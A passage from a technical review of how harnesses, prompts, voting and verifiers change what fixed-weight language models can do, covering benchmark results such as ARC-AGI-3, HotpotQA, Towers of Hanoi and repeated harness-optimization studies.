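| Target model, starting harness | 70.7% | 82.5% |
| Target model, optimized harnesses | 70.7–73.2% | 88.9–92.1% |
| Stronger system, starting harness | 78.0% | 92.1% |

The percentages are consistent with sets of 41 hard HotpotQA questions and 63 hard AppWorld tasks, so the model solved at most one more HotpotQA question with the new harnesses than with the old one. With the new harnesses it also solved four to six more AppWorld tasks, which is better evidence of expansion. But it solved just as many AppWorld tasks with the old harness and more reasoning effort, so an assessor testing at high effort would have measured the same coverage.

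Kim and colleagues also ran a HotpotQA search that included more hard questions. Accuracy on the hard test questions rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, but coverage stayed at 73.2%. In another run, they tested all 40 candidate harnesses in case the selection rule had discarded a better one. None matched the larger model on hard questions at any number of attempts.

A small model can outperform a larger one if the larger one has a worse harness. GPT-OSS-20B with an optimized harness answered 89.0% of all HotpotQA questions correctly at least once, compared with 85.3% for GPT-OSS-120B with the starting harness. The larger model would probably also have improved with a better harness.

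The usual scoring requires an exact match, so it rejects "Marcy Playground was formed first" when the reference answer is "Marcy Playground". Under that rule, Qwen3-32B scored lower than Qwen3-8B. Scores can therefore rise just because answers get shorter, which may have happened in AFlow's HotpotQA results. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by accepting correct answers in full sentences.

### Games in which the agent writes its own tools

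After the poor results on Terminal-Bench, Wang and colleagues looked for tasks with more to gain from a change of harness. They chose ARC-AGI-3, a set of games on a grid of coloured cells. The player receives no rules and no stated goal, and has to work out both by acting. If people need $h$ actions to finish a level and the agent needs $a$, the score for that level is

$$\min\left(1.15,\ (h/a)^2\right).$$

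An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more in the game's overall score.

The starting point was VISTA, a strong hand-made harness for visual games, with its memory switched off. One variant let the agent keep and revise notes about the game. Another also let it write tools, skills and hooks (rules that run automatically after certain events). Every run had a limit of 2,000 game actions.

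| 25 public games | Claude Opus 4.8, score | Claude Opus 4.8, levels per game | GPT-5.6 Terra, score | GPT-5.6 Terra, levels per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed harness | 43.3 | 4.5 of 7.3 | 21.1 | 3.5 of 7.3 |
| Agent revises its notes | 59.3 | 5.4 of 7.3 | 25.9 | 4.6 of 7.3 |
| Agent also writes tools, skills and hooks | 77.5 | 6.2 of 7.3 | 38.2 | 4.8 of 7.3 |

In one game, the player has to match symbols that may be rotated or mirrored. With notes alone, GPT-5.6 Terra misjudged the size of the symbols and tried one combination after another. It finished one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could write tools, it wrote a short program that read the exact pixels and compared the symbols in every orientation. It then finished all six levels in 256 actions.

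In another game, Opus 4.8 finished all eight levels with or without tools, but tools reduced the total from 271 actions to 104. The game involves rotating rings of tiles, and Opus wrote a program that searched for the shortest sequence of moves. Terra's averages also show that tools improved efficiency more than the number of levels completed. Adding tools to notes raised its score by 12 points, but the average number of levels it completed per game rose only from 4.6 to 4.8.

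Wang and colleagues think harness revision works here because the games are hard, unfamiliar and give detailed feedback during play. Specialized tools also matter more in these games than on Terminal-Bench, where the shell already provides most of what the model needs.

Some of the gain comes from what people added to the harness. In the VISTA versions without tool-writing, the agent could not examine pixels with a program. The researchers supplied the functions for writing and running tools. The models chose which tools to build, but a person could have given them a general tool for running code from the start. The agents' budgets were equal only in game actions. Thinking and running a search program do not count towards the limit, so the agents with tools may have used more computation.

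Results for single games vary a lot, so the averages over 25 games are more reliable than any one example. On the symbol game, for instance, Opus 4.8 scored 71.4 in plain Claude Code but 0.6 in the fixed version of VISTA. Each harness applied to a single game, so these results don't show that the agent can write a harness that works on others.

A second set of games, five tasks from EdgeBench, had a stricter budget. The agent spends 12 hours writing a program that plays a game such as NetHack or manages a simulated theme park, and time spent revising the harness counted towards those 12 hours. Revision raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 for Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4, although it lowered the score in three of the ten pairings of model and game. The gains were much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3, but the starting harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, already let the agents write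 and run programs.

### One model, two hand-made harnesses

People can produce an even larger difference on ARC-AGI-3 without automated search. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives September 2026 scores of 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, on a set of games that is not fully public. These are the model's best scores in each harness, and they used different levels of reasoning effort. At the same high setting, the scores were 54.8% and 99.9%.

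In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and compresses the earlier part of a conversation when it gets too long. The Provider Adapter was the better harness and also cost less, at about 19,000 US dollars for the high setting, compared with 41,000 in the Standard harness.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of the same two features on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With both features on, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.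 OpenAI benefits from higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's figures for Astra confirm that the features matter.

OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, but the official harness did not give them access to it. Restoring that access is better use of an existing ability, though it also increased what the model could do in practice. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness, but Sol finished all six levels with the new settings.

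Such differences can distort comparisons between models. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The article also notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

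### Which tasks show expansion

Expansion appears mainly in tasks where the model must gather information or keep track of a changing situation, and where the starting harness prevents it from doing so. A second search that finds a missing article can make a question answerable. In the games, pixel-reading tools and retained reasoning let models finish levels they had been stuck on. The gain in coverage is smaller on AppWorld, where each action changes what the model can see next.

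In text classification, where the harness supplies everything in one prompt, the gains were mostly in reliability. The gains in software repair were also mainly in reliability, because most of the recovered attempts had failed through an avoidable mistake. On Terminal-Bench, the gains came largely from making several attempts.

How much optimization expands what a model can do also depends on the starting harness. If the HotpotQA harness had already searched for newly found names, the same optimization would have had less to add. For ARC-AGI-3, it is unclear how many of the extra levels were out of reach before. Wang and colleagues did not give the fixed harness 64 or 128 separate attempts at each game, so it might have solved some of those levels with more attempts.

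## What fixed weights limit and what they do not

Researchers have found limits on what a single prompt can get a fixed model to do. If the model can be called repeatedly and given a memory, there is almost no limit in theory, but errors and cost limit what it can do in practice.

### A prompt as evidence about the task

A model that has trained on many kinds of text has to work out which kind it is reading before it can predict what comes next. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, use this idea to analyse prompts. Let $P(\tau)$ be the share of task $\tau$ in the training data, where a task might be translating French or adding up a list of numbers. After reading a text $s$, a perfectly trained model predicts the next piece of text $x$ with a weighted average over the tasks:

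$$P(x \mid s) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid s)\, P(x \mid s, \tau), \qquad P(\tau \mid s) \propto P(s \mid \tau)\, P(\tau).$$

A prompt is the first part of $s$. It shifts weight toward the tasks that were likely to produce that text and away from the rest. A long enough prompt can move nearly all the weight to one particular task from the training data. If a task was absent from the training data, $P(\tau)$ is zero and no prompt can give it any weight.

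Genewein and colleagues tested this on coin flips, where they could calculate the best possible prediction. They trained small neural networks on sequences from coins with every possible bias. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the ideal network predicts heads with probability $(h+1)/(n+2)$. Suppose the user wants it to predict a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A prompt of eight flips with one head gives a prediction of 20%, but one more head raises it to 27%. A prompt of 98 flips with 19 heads also gives 20%, and one more head raises it only to 21%.

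The researchers used prompts of six flips, and even the best fell short of the ideal prediction. They then tried *soft prompts*, which are lists of numbers that don't correspond to any real token and are fed directly into the network. Six such lists were enough to reach the ideal.

Combining two tasks was harder. The new target was a coin that lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with each equally likely. The prompt had to rule out a fair coin while leaving both biased coins possible. No sequence of flips can do both, because mostly heads suggests the 80% coin, mostly tails suggests the 20% coin, and an even mixture suggests a fair coin. Even 25 soft prompt vectors failed, although retraining the weights succeeded. Both coins were in the training data, so a prompt can fail even when the model has seen every part of the task.

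### How far these limits apply to language models

The theory assumes that training produced an ideal predictor and that the prompt consists of ordinary tokens. Soft prompts violate the second assumption. With the right soft prompt, even an untrained transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) predicted coin flips almost as well as possible, at least for sequences of the length used in tuning. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can use soft prompts, but a customer who can only send text cannot. The designer models described so far write text and code, not soft prompts.

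A larger difficulty is that nobody can list the tasks in a language model's training data. Genewein and colleagues count a task as substantially new only if it requires behaviour unlike anything in the training mixture, and they acknowledge this is hard to judge for large models. If the training data taught a model to follow written instructions, that one skill covers a huge number of tasks absent from the data.

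They also consider an extreme case, an ideal predictor that gives some weight to every pattern a computer could produce. A prompt can bring this predictor close to any such pattern, but the prompt may have to be very long, and greater accuracy requires a longer one. Whether short prompts would be enough is an open problem.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), cited by Genewein and colleagues, analysed attention in real transformers. Attention is the computation that determines how much each earlier token affects the current one. They found that prompts and tuned prefixes can bring out skills a model already has, but may be unable to teach it tasks that need new patterns of attention. This does not prove that prompts can never teach such tasks, and a task that looks new may need only a new combination of old patterns.

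In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) proved that there is a transformer that can approximate any function in a very broad class, given the right soft prompt. The class covers functions whose output never changes too sharply when the input changes a little. They also proved that there are sets of examples that a given single-layer transformer cannot memorize, however long the prompt. The first result shows that a suitable transformer exists, not that any particular model on sale is one.

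All of this concerns what a prompt can do by itself. A harness can also call the model repeatedly and give it the results of earlier calls.

### Any computation, given a memory

A model that can read only a fixed number of tokens and always gives the same reply to the same input is equivalent to a very large table of inputs and replies. Such a table can't check whether two lists match if the lists can be arbitrarily long. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that an external memory removes this restriction without changing the weights.

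He used a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape of symbols, a position on the tape, and a finite table of rules. Each rule says what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next, given the current state and the symbol at the current position. Some Turing machines are *universal*, which means that they can carry out any computation if the tape starts with a description of it. Schuurmans chose a universal machine with 15 states and two symbols and wrote a prompt for each state. The harness then repeats three steps:

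1. It fetches the prompt for the current state from memory and inserts the symbol at the current position on the tape.
2. The model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, replies with the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state.
3. The harness copies these into memory. It stops if the reply contains the instruction to halt.

Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but one state ignores the symbol, so there are only 29 different inputs. Schuurmans switched off the randomness in the model's replies, ran all 29 inputs and found every reply correct. Every computation, however long, uses only these inputs, so the system can carry it out correctly as long as the memory is large enough.

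Schuurmans restricted the harness to simple operations, such as matching patterns in text and adding one to a counter, so that it could not do the real computing. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), which he later wrote with two colleagues, calls the need for these text-matching programs a weakness of the first result and argues that a language model can be universal without an external memory.

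### Why universality promises so little

In Schuurmans's proof, the model, Flan-U-PaLM, follows 29 rules that a few lines of ordinary code could follow faster. Some other models failed at this task. Flan-U-PaLM could not reliably handle instructions of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else", so Schuurmans rewrote the rules without them. He called the model's behaviour brittle.

The system is also slow because it needs one model call for every step of the Turing machine. If a call takes a second, a computation with a billion steps takes about 32 years.

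Most importantly, somebody has to write the program on the tape. If that program contains a method for solving a hard problem, the ability to solve it comes mainly from whoever found the method. The same is true of harnesses in general. A harness $H$ can contain any program at all, including one that ignores the model and solves the task alone, so the best possible score over all harnesses says almost nothing about the model. A more useful quantity is

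$$\max_{H \in \mathcal{H}_B} J(M, H),$$

where $\mathcal{H}_B$ contains only the harnesses that a designer can find, and a user can run, within a budget $B$. Universality shows that fixed weights put no ceiling on what some harness could compute. It doesn't show that anyone can find that harness.

### Errors over many steps

Schuurmans could test every input in advance. Real tasks vary too much for that, and the model will sometimes make mistakes. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, each step fails 1% of the time, and a single failure ruins the result. If failures are independent, the chance of success is

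$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004,$$

or about one in 23,000.

Now let the harness ask for each step three times, independently, and take the majority answer. A step fails only if at least two of the three tries are wrong, which happens with probability

$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003.$$

The chance that all 1,000 steps succeed is then about 74%. With five tries per step it is 99%.

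The vote has to happen at each step. Three complete attempts at the whole task would use as many calls, but the chance that at least one is right is about 0.01%. A harness that divides a task well can therefore make a model fairly reliable where it would otherwise almost always fail. The harness must be able to identify where one step ends and the next begins, and detect when two answers are the same.

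### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models working alone succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed almost completely with more.

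Their system makes a separate call for each move. It samples answers until one is ahead of every other by $k$ votes. If a single answer is right with probability $p$, and all the wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the right answer wins the vote with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\dfrac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}.$$

The system also discards replies longer than 750 tokens or that break the required format, because these are more often wrong. With GPT-4.1 mini and $k = 3$, it made all million moves correctly.

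The researchers gave the model the previous move, the position of every disk and a two-sentence winning strategy in each prompt. If the last move did not involve the smallest disk, the model moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The model therefore never had to plan. The researchers also knew the right answer to every step, so they could measure error rates on a sample of steps and choose the model and $k$ before the full run.

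Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary code can solve the puzzle. They wanted to test whether a model can reliably carry out a long plan, and for that purpose the result is impressive. It is much weaker evidence that a fixed model can solve long problems without being given a plan.

A small first experiment on that question used multiplication. The model itself split each problem into two smaller ones, voted on the split, solved the parts and voted on how to combine them. With enough votes, GPT-4.1 mini solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones. But multiplication has a well-known method that works by splitting the problem up, and the model has probably seen it many times in training.

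### Correlated errors

Voting works because the model makes different mistakes on separate tries. But all the tries use the same weights, so an input that causes a mistake once may cause it every time. Repeated mistakes are the first of three practical limits, along with weak verifiers and cost.

Even in the Towers of Hanoi, where the steps are nearly identical, errors were not fully independent. If every step had been equally difficult, at most one or two of the million steps would have had wrong answers in both of the first two votes. The actual number was much higher until the researchers discarded long and badly formatted replies. Step 10,241 needed 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but in the published wrong answers the model read one list from top to bottom and tried to move the wrong disk.

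The right answer won that vote because it was still the most common one. If a wrong answer is more common, extra votes make the result worse. Suppose the model gets a step right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%. By the formula above, the right answer wins 23% of votes that require a lead of three and 2% of votes that require a lead of ten. One such step in a million-step run would probably make the run fail.

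Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between tries or using several different models. A designer that reads the traces might also find what confused the model and fix it, for example by labelling the top disk. These remedies work when the wording causes the confusion, but not when the model lacks the knowledge or skill to do the step, however the harness presents it.

### Weak verifiers

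When most attempts fail, the right answer can't win a vote, so the harness needs a verifier to identify it. Suppose 10% of attempts are right, and the verifier accepts all of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 100 right answers and 45 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right 69% of the time. Making more attempts raises the chance that the verifier accepts something, but doesn't change this percentage.

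Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, analyse this problem in general. If $r$ is the share of attempts that are right, $c$ the share of right answers that the verifier accepts and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts, the accuracy of accepted answers is

$$\frac{r c}{r c + (1 - r) f}.$$

The same verifier becomes less useful as tasks get harder. With $c = 1$ and $f = 5\%$:

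| Attempts that are right | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

When only 10% of attempts are right, the verifier could accept at most about 0.6% of the wrong ones if 95% of the answers it accepts are to be right.

Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect on the programming benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original unit tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests to check which accepted programs were correct. In one task, a program had to return the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also rounded decimals down to whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained no decimals.

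Weaker models wrote more programs of this kind. For several of them, accepted programs were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts could have closed the gap. The formula still applies to newer models, but the exact results may not, because the models tested are old and the gap came largely from tasks with poor tests.

More attempts can even do harm when tasks differ in difficulty. Stroebl and colleagues estimated that Llama 3.1 8B found 58% of HumanEval tasks easy, with 87% of attempts right, and the other 42% hard, with 13% right. The unit tests accepted a quarter of wrong programs. From these figures, one can work out what happens if the harness stops at the first accepted program:

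| Attempt | Tasks on which the tests accept this attempt | Share of those programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| First | 67% | 84% |
| Second | 15% | 58% |
| Third | 7% | 42% |

Most of the easy tasks are finished after one attempt, and wrong programs are more common among the hard tasks that remain. If the harm from a wrong program equals the benefit of a correct one, the harness should stop after two attempts. In the experiments, when the harm was four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested. For a few models, accuracy fell more slowly with more attempts, and many more attempts were worthwhile when mistakes did little harm.

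A harness can take a vote among several accepted answers instead of returning the first. In the earlier example, 69% of accepted answers are right. Waiting until one answer leads by three votes would raise accuracy to about 92%, provided that the errors are independent and every task has the same 10% success rate. Voting would not help on a task where the verifier keeps accepting the same wrong answer.

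Mathematical proofs in a formal language are an exception. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so $f$ is zero in the formula. If the model has any chance of writing the proof, it will succeed given enough attempts.

### Cost

"Eventually" can mean a very long time. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of writing a correct proof on each attempt needs a million attempts on average, even with a perfect checker.

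For tasks that a harness can split into steps, the cost depends mainly on how often the model gets each step right. Using the formula for the vote, one can calculate the lead that the Towers of Hanoi system would need for a 95% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle:

| Errors per step | Lead needed | Average votes per step | Model calls for the puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 3 | 3.2 million |
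| 1% | 4 | 4.1 | 4.3 million |
| 10% | 8 | 10 | 10 million |
| 40% | 42 | 210 | 220 million |

At a 50% error rate, no lead is large enough in the worst case, where all the wrong answers agree. Adding steps matters much less, because the required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

The strongest model isn't necessarily the best choice. Of the models that Meyerson and colleagues compared, OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest errors per step, but GPT-4.1 mini was the cheapest commercial model for the whole puzzle. Some reasoning models would have cost more than GPT-4.1 mini even if they had never made a mistake, because each of the million calls would have cost more.

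Cost rises steeply when the harness can't divide the task finely. If the model makes errors on 1% of steps, a call that covers 1,000 steps almost never gets all of them right, so the harness would have to sample a huge number of replies before the same correct one appeared often enough. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, solving the puzzle this way would cost about 17,000 times as much as making one call per step. A fixed model may therefore be able to do every step of a task but be too expensive to use for the whole task until someone finds a good way to divide it.

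## Whether gains keep growing over repeated rounds

A designer model can search for better ways to divide a task in every round. Benchmark scores can't be used to test whether the gains grow without bound, because a score can't exceed 100%.

Testing whether gains grow without bound requires a scale with no maximum. Compute-equivalent gain qualifies because a harness can in principle improve performance as much as any multiple of the model's training compute would. Task length also qualifies because a model's time horizon can grow from an hour to a week to a year. On either scale, "without bound" means that the fixed model will eventually pass any given level, with no limit on how many rounds that takes.

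### Three curves that start the same way

Suppose the first round of a search brings a compute-equivalent gain of 5. Successive gains multiply, so it is easier to add their logarithms. If $\ell_i$ is the logarithm of the gain from round $i$, the total gain after $n$ rounds is

$$G_n = e^{\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_n}, \qquad \ell_1 = \ln 5.$$

The table shows the total gain under three invented patterns:

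| Rounds | Each round adds half the logarithmic gain of the last | Round $n$ adds 1/$n$ of the first | Each round adds as much as the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 25 |
| 3 | 16.7 | 19.1 | 125 |
| 5 | 22.6 | 39.4 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 24.9 | 111 | 9.8 million |
| 100 | 25.0 | 4,200 | 8 × 10<sup>69</sup> |

If the first round gives a fivefold gain and each later logarithmic gain is half the one before, the logarithmic gains never add up to more than twice the first, so the total gain never passes 5<sup>2</sup>, or 25-fold. If round $n$ instead adds 1/$n$ of the first logarithmic gain, the total has no ceiling, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … eventually exceeds any number, but it takes 41 rounds to pass 1,000-fold. If every round adds the same logarithmic gain as the first, the total grows exponentially.

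The two shrinking patterns are identical after two rounds and only 14% apart after three, so shrinking gains don't show that there is a ceiling. The ratio of each logarithmic gain to the one before is more informative. It stays at 1/2 in the halving pattern, rises from 1/2 through 2/3 and 3/4 towards 1 in the 1/$n$ pattern, and is always 1 in the exponential pattern.

To estimate that ratio, researchers would have to run one search for many rounds, with the same number of attempts in each. They would have to score the results on an open-ended scale, using fresh held-out tasks. They would also need several independent searches, because one lucky edit can change the shape of a single search's curve. No published study appears to meet all these conditions.

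Later gains are also harder to measure. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (Tian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large a difference between two harnesses must be before researchers can trust it. On DeepPlanning, a travel-planning benchmark scored from 0 to 1, the difference must be 0.07 if each harness attempts the task set once, 0.035 with four attempts and 0.02 with sixteen. Suppose the first round gains 0.08 and each later round gains half as much as the one before. Confirming the third gain, 0.02, would take sixteen attempts per harness, and confirming the fourth, 0.01, would take about fifty.

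Picking the best of many candidates can also produce a rising curve when nothing has improved. If a search compares $K$ candidates and each measurement has random error of typical size $s$, the winner's score is too high by an average of at most

$$s\sqrt{2 \ln K}.$$

With 30 candidates, each evaluated once with an error of 0.023, this limit is 0.06, larger than many reported gains. Tian and colleagues reduce the problem by measuring the winner again before the next round.

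### Optimizing the same agent twice

Most studies optimize an agent once and report the gain. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) optimized an agent, added new tasks and then optimized it again. They all work at RELAI.ai, whose own method, RELAI-VCL, was one of the three they compared. This is a conflict of interest, although they have published the agents so that others can check them.

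Every method used GPT-5.5 as both the target model and the designer. The first search used 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, and the second added 10 more with a longer time limit. Each search had a budget of 200 attempts. In the tests, each agent tried every task twice.

| Attempts that succeeded | 12 tasks, after the first search | All 22 tasks, before the second search | All 22 tasks, after the second search |
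|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, never optimized | 62.5% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| Meta-Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 77.3% |

GEPA changed only the prompt, which grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first search and 195 after the second. The new text was mostly lessons named after particular tasks. Wang and colleagues see this as overfitting, and note that GEPA's agent did worse than the starting agent on the 22 tasks until the second search included them.

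Meta-Harness made more general repairs. In the first search, it improved how the harness detects that a command has finished and handles badly formed tool calls. In the second, it added code to shorten long terminal output, and the score fell by 9 points. The researchers report that every candidate from the second search did worse than the existing agent. Keeping the existing agent would have prevented the fall.

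RELAI-VCL rejects any edit that helps with new tasks but breaks a task the agent could already solve. One edit it accepted added a final check that looks for a way to test the work before the agent can declare a task complete. Wang and colleagues conclude that gains compounded only when the search itself protected against breaking solved tasks.

The differences are too small to support that conclusion firmly. One attempt changes the score by 4.2 points on the 12 tasks and by 2.3 points on the 22. GEPA's agent succeeded on one fewer attempt than the starting agent, and RELAI-VCL's second search added two successes in 44 attempts. The final test also used the same tasks as the second search, so it doesn't show whether the second round of improvements works on new tasks.

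The middle column is not a pure test of new tasks either, because it includes the 12 tasks from the first search. If the same attempts count in both columns, removing the attempts on those 12 tasks leaves 20 on new ones. The starting agent succeeded in 10 of these, GEPA's in 7, RELAI-VCL's in 13 and Meta-Harness's in 14. By this measure RELAI-VCL did not transfer best, although a difference of one attempt means little.

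A rule that rejects any edit that breaks a solved task could also slow later rounds. If a typical edit had a 2% chance of breaking any given task, independently of the others, 82% of edits would pass with 10 solved tasks, but only 13% would pass with 100. The search would then need more proposals to find each acceptable edit, even if the designer were as good as before.

### Nine designers and up to twenty rounds

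*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) followed longer searches by nine designer models. Each designer improved a harness for DeepSeek V4 Flash, starting from one that had only a shell tool and a way to submit an answer. It had up to 20 rounds, 48 hours and 1,000 steps of its own work, and could test its harness on 160 validation tasks. The researchers then ran the final version on 448 held-out tasks.

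The tasks cover search (finding facts on the web and answering expert-level questions), office work and general agent tasks. Search and office work each count for 40% of the overall score.

| Held-out score by designer | Search | Office | General | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
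| GLM-5.2 | 45.4 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 36.3 | 37.8 | 59.4 | 41.5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 33.6 | 41.7 | 56.3 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 34.8 | 38.8 | 50.0 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34.4 | 39.1 | 48.4 | 39.1 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 34.5 | 38.1 | 48.4 | 38.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 24.2 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 35.9 |
| Hand-made harnesses, one per domain | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

Search accounts for about four fifths of Sol's overall gain and even more of Opus 4.8's. The designers had added tools for searching the web and reading pages, which the starting harness lacked. Adding them is a large improvement that a designer can make only once, although later rounds can refine the tools.

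Huang and colleagues describe the typical search as saturating early: the designer finds a good structure within a few rounds, then makes changes that don't help or do harm. They publish the full paths of three of the lower-scoring designers:

| Designer | Best validation score | Validation score of the final version |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46.5, in round 3 | 42.6, in round 15 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 49.7, in round 10 | 45.4, in round 18 |
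| Kimi K2.7 Code | 45.9, in round 13 | 45.9, restored after round 20 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro added web and file tools in the first three rounds, then adjusted prompts, filters and completion rules without beating its early score. It labeled that score an outlier but never reran the harness to check. Qwen3.6-27B wrote a faulty verifier in round 15 that crashed 159 of 160 tasks, and later repairs recovered only part of the loss. Kimi K2.7 Code tested seven more ideas after its best round, found no improvement and went back to the version from that round.

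The target model can score higher than these plateaus. Sol designed for the same target and reached 46.3 on the held-out tasks, while these three designers reached about 39. Some of the decline comes from poor record-keeping, which a few lines of code could fix by restoring the best version automatically. Some of the early peaks may be luck. When Qwen3.6-27B submitted the same code in three different rounds, its scores varied by up to 2.2 points.

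Two designers, Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2, each ran with limits of 10, 15 and 20 rounds, with more time and steps at each higher limit. Their held-out scores rose with every increase, which is evidence against a very early ceiling, but each search ran only once. In the main experiment, Qwen3.7-Max stopped after 15 of its 20 allowed rounds. If its score at the 20-round limit comes from that same run, extra rounds can't explain why it scored higher than at the 15-round limit.

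Huang and colleagues also point to a rise in their measure of search progress, which averages the best validation score so far over all the rounds allowed. A longer budget would usually raise that average even if the best score stayed the same, because the weak early rounds would make up a smaller share of it.

A score can keep rising while each extra point costs more. Designer fees were more than 500 US dollars for Sol's search but less than 40 each for GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max, and GLM-5.2 finished only 2.8 points behind Sol. However, this compares different designers rather than successive rounds of one search.

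### Which failures remain when a search stops

In DeepPlanning, the target uses tools to find flights, hotels and attractions, then submits a travel plan that a program scores. A run that submits no plan scores zero. If $r$ is the share of runs that deliver a plan and $q$ is the average score of the delivered plans, the overall score is

$$S = r\,q.$$

A harness that only makes the model deliver more often cannot raise $S$ above $q$. Tian and colleagues used this limit to work out where the gains came from and why they stopped. Kimi K3 was the designer, and the targets were two small Qwen models with fixed weights. The searches used 48 development tasks, and another 72 were held out.

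| | Qwen3.5-4B, 13 rounds | Qwen3.5-9B, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out score | 0.164 to 0.297 | 0.323 to 0.442 |
| Development runs that deliver a plan | 59% to 88% | already 97% |
| Development runs that get stuck in a loop or use up their steps | 64% to 37% | 39% to 17% |
| Development runs that fail mainly because of a poor plan | 10% to 28% | stays at 25% |

The smaller model improved mostly because more of its runs delivered a plan. The average score of its delivered plans also rose, from 0.27 to 0.33, but this seems to be because it now finished different tasks. On tasks it could finish both with and without the new harness, its plans improved too little to distinguish from noise. If delivered plans kept the same average score of 0.33, delivering one on every run would raise the development score only from 0.29 to 0.33, so further progress would require better plans.

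With the 9B model, the plans improved, but a quarter of runs still failed because the plan was poor. Tian and colleagues then trained a small set of additional weights on the model's own successful traces. Even with the original harness, this cut the share of held-out runs that failed because of poor plans from 28% to 5%, and the score reached 0.454. The model could therefore still improve a lot on these tasks, though this method changed the weights.

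A better harness search might also have achieved some of that gain. The designer read a report that began with figures such as blocked tool calls and did not total the requirements the plans had failed. Tian and colleagues therefore attribute the ceiling to this report rather than to harness search in general. They first tried adding the missing information with a different target model, and it brought no measurable gain.

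A plateau can also end suddenly. The same researchers ran 13 rounds on WebArena-Lite, where the 9B model completes tasks on websites, and the development score rose from 0.234 to 0.375. Most of that rise, about 0.12, came from a single edit in round 10 that let the model see its two most recent pages in full instead of only the latest. Extrapolating from the first nine rounds would not have predicted this gain. The Darwin Gödel Machine also found its best software-repair agent late in an 80-round run.

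### Growth from inside and outside the loop

These curves can combine two kinds of growth. *Internal growth* is the growth that would remain if the designer's weights, the price of computing, the available tools and the supply of tasks all stayed fixed while the loop ran. It can come only from what the loop has produced, such as better notes or a better designer program. *External growth* comes from a change in any of those four conditions.

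Gains can grow when a newer model becomes the designer. On OfficeQA, for example, five successive GPT releases, used as designers, brought increasingly large gains to the same target model. This source of growth is external, because a loop whose designer has fixed weights can't produce a newer designer model itself.

Cheaper inference lets a search run for more rounds on the same budget, but how much this helps depends on how the gains change from round to round. If the budget covers 20 rounds instead of 10, the total gain rises from 111 to about 327 under the 1/$n$ pattern but stays at about 25 under the halving pattern. New tools can raise the ceiling.

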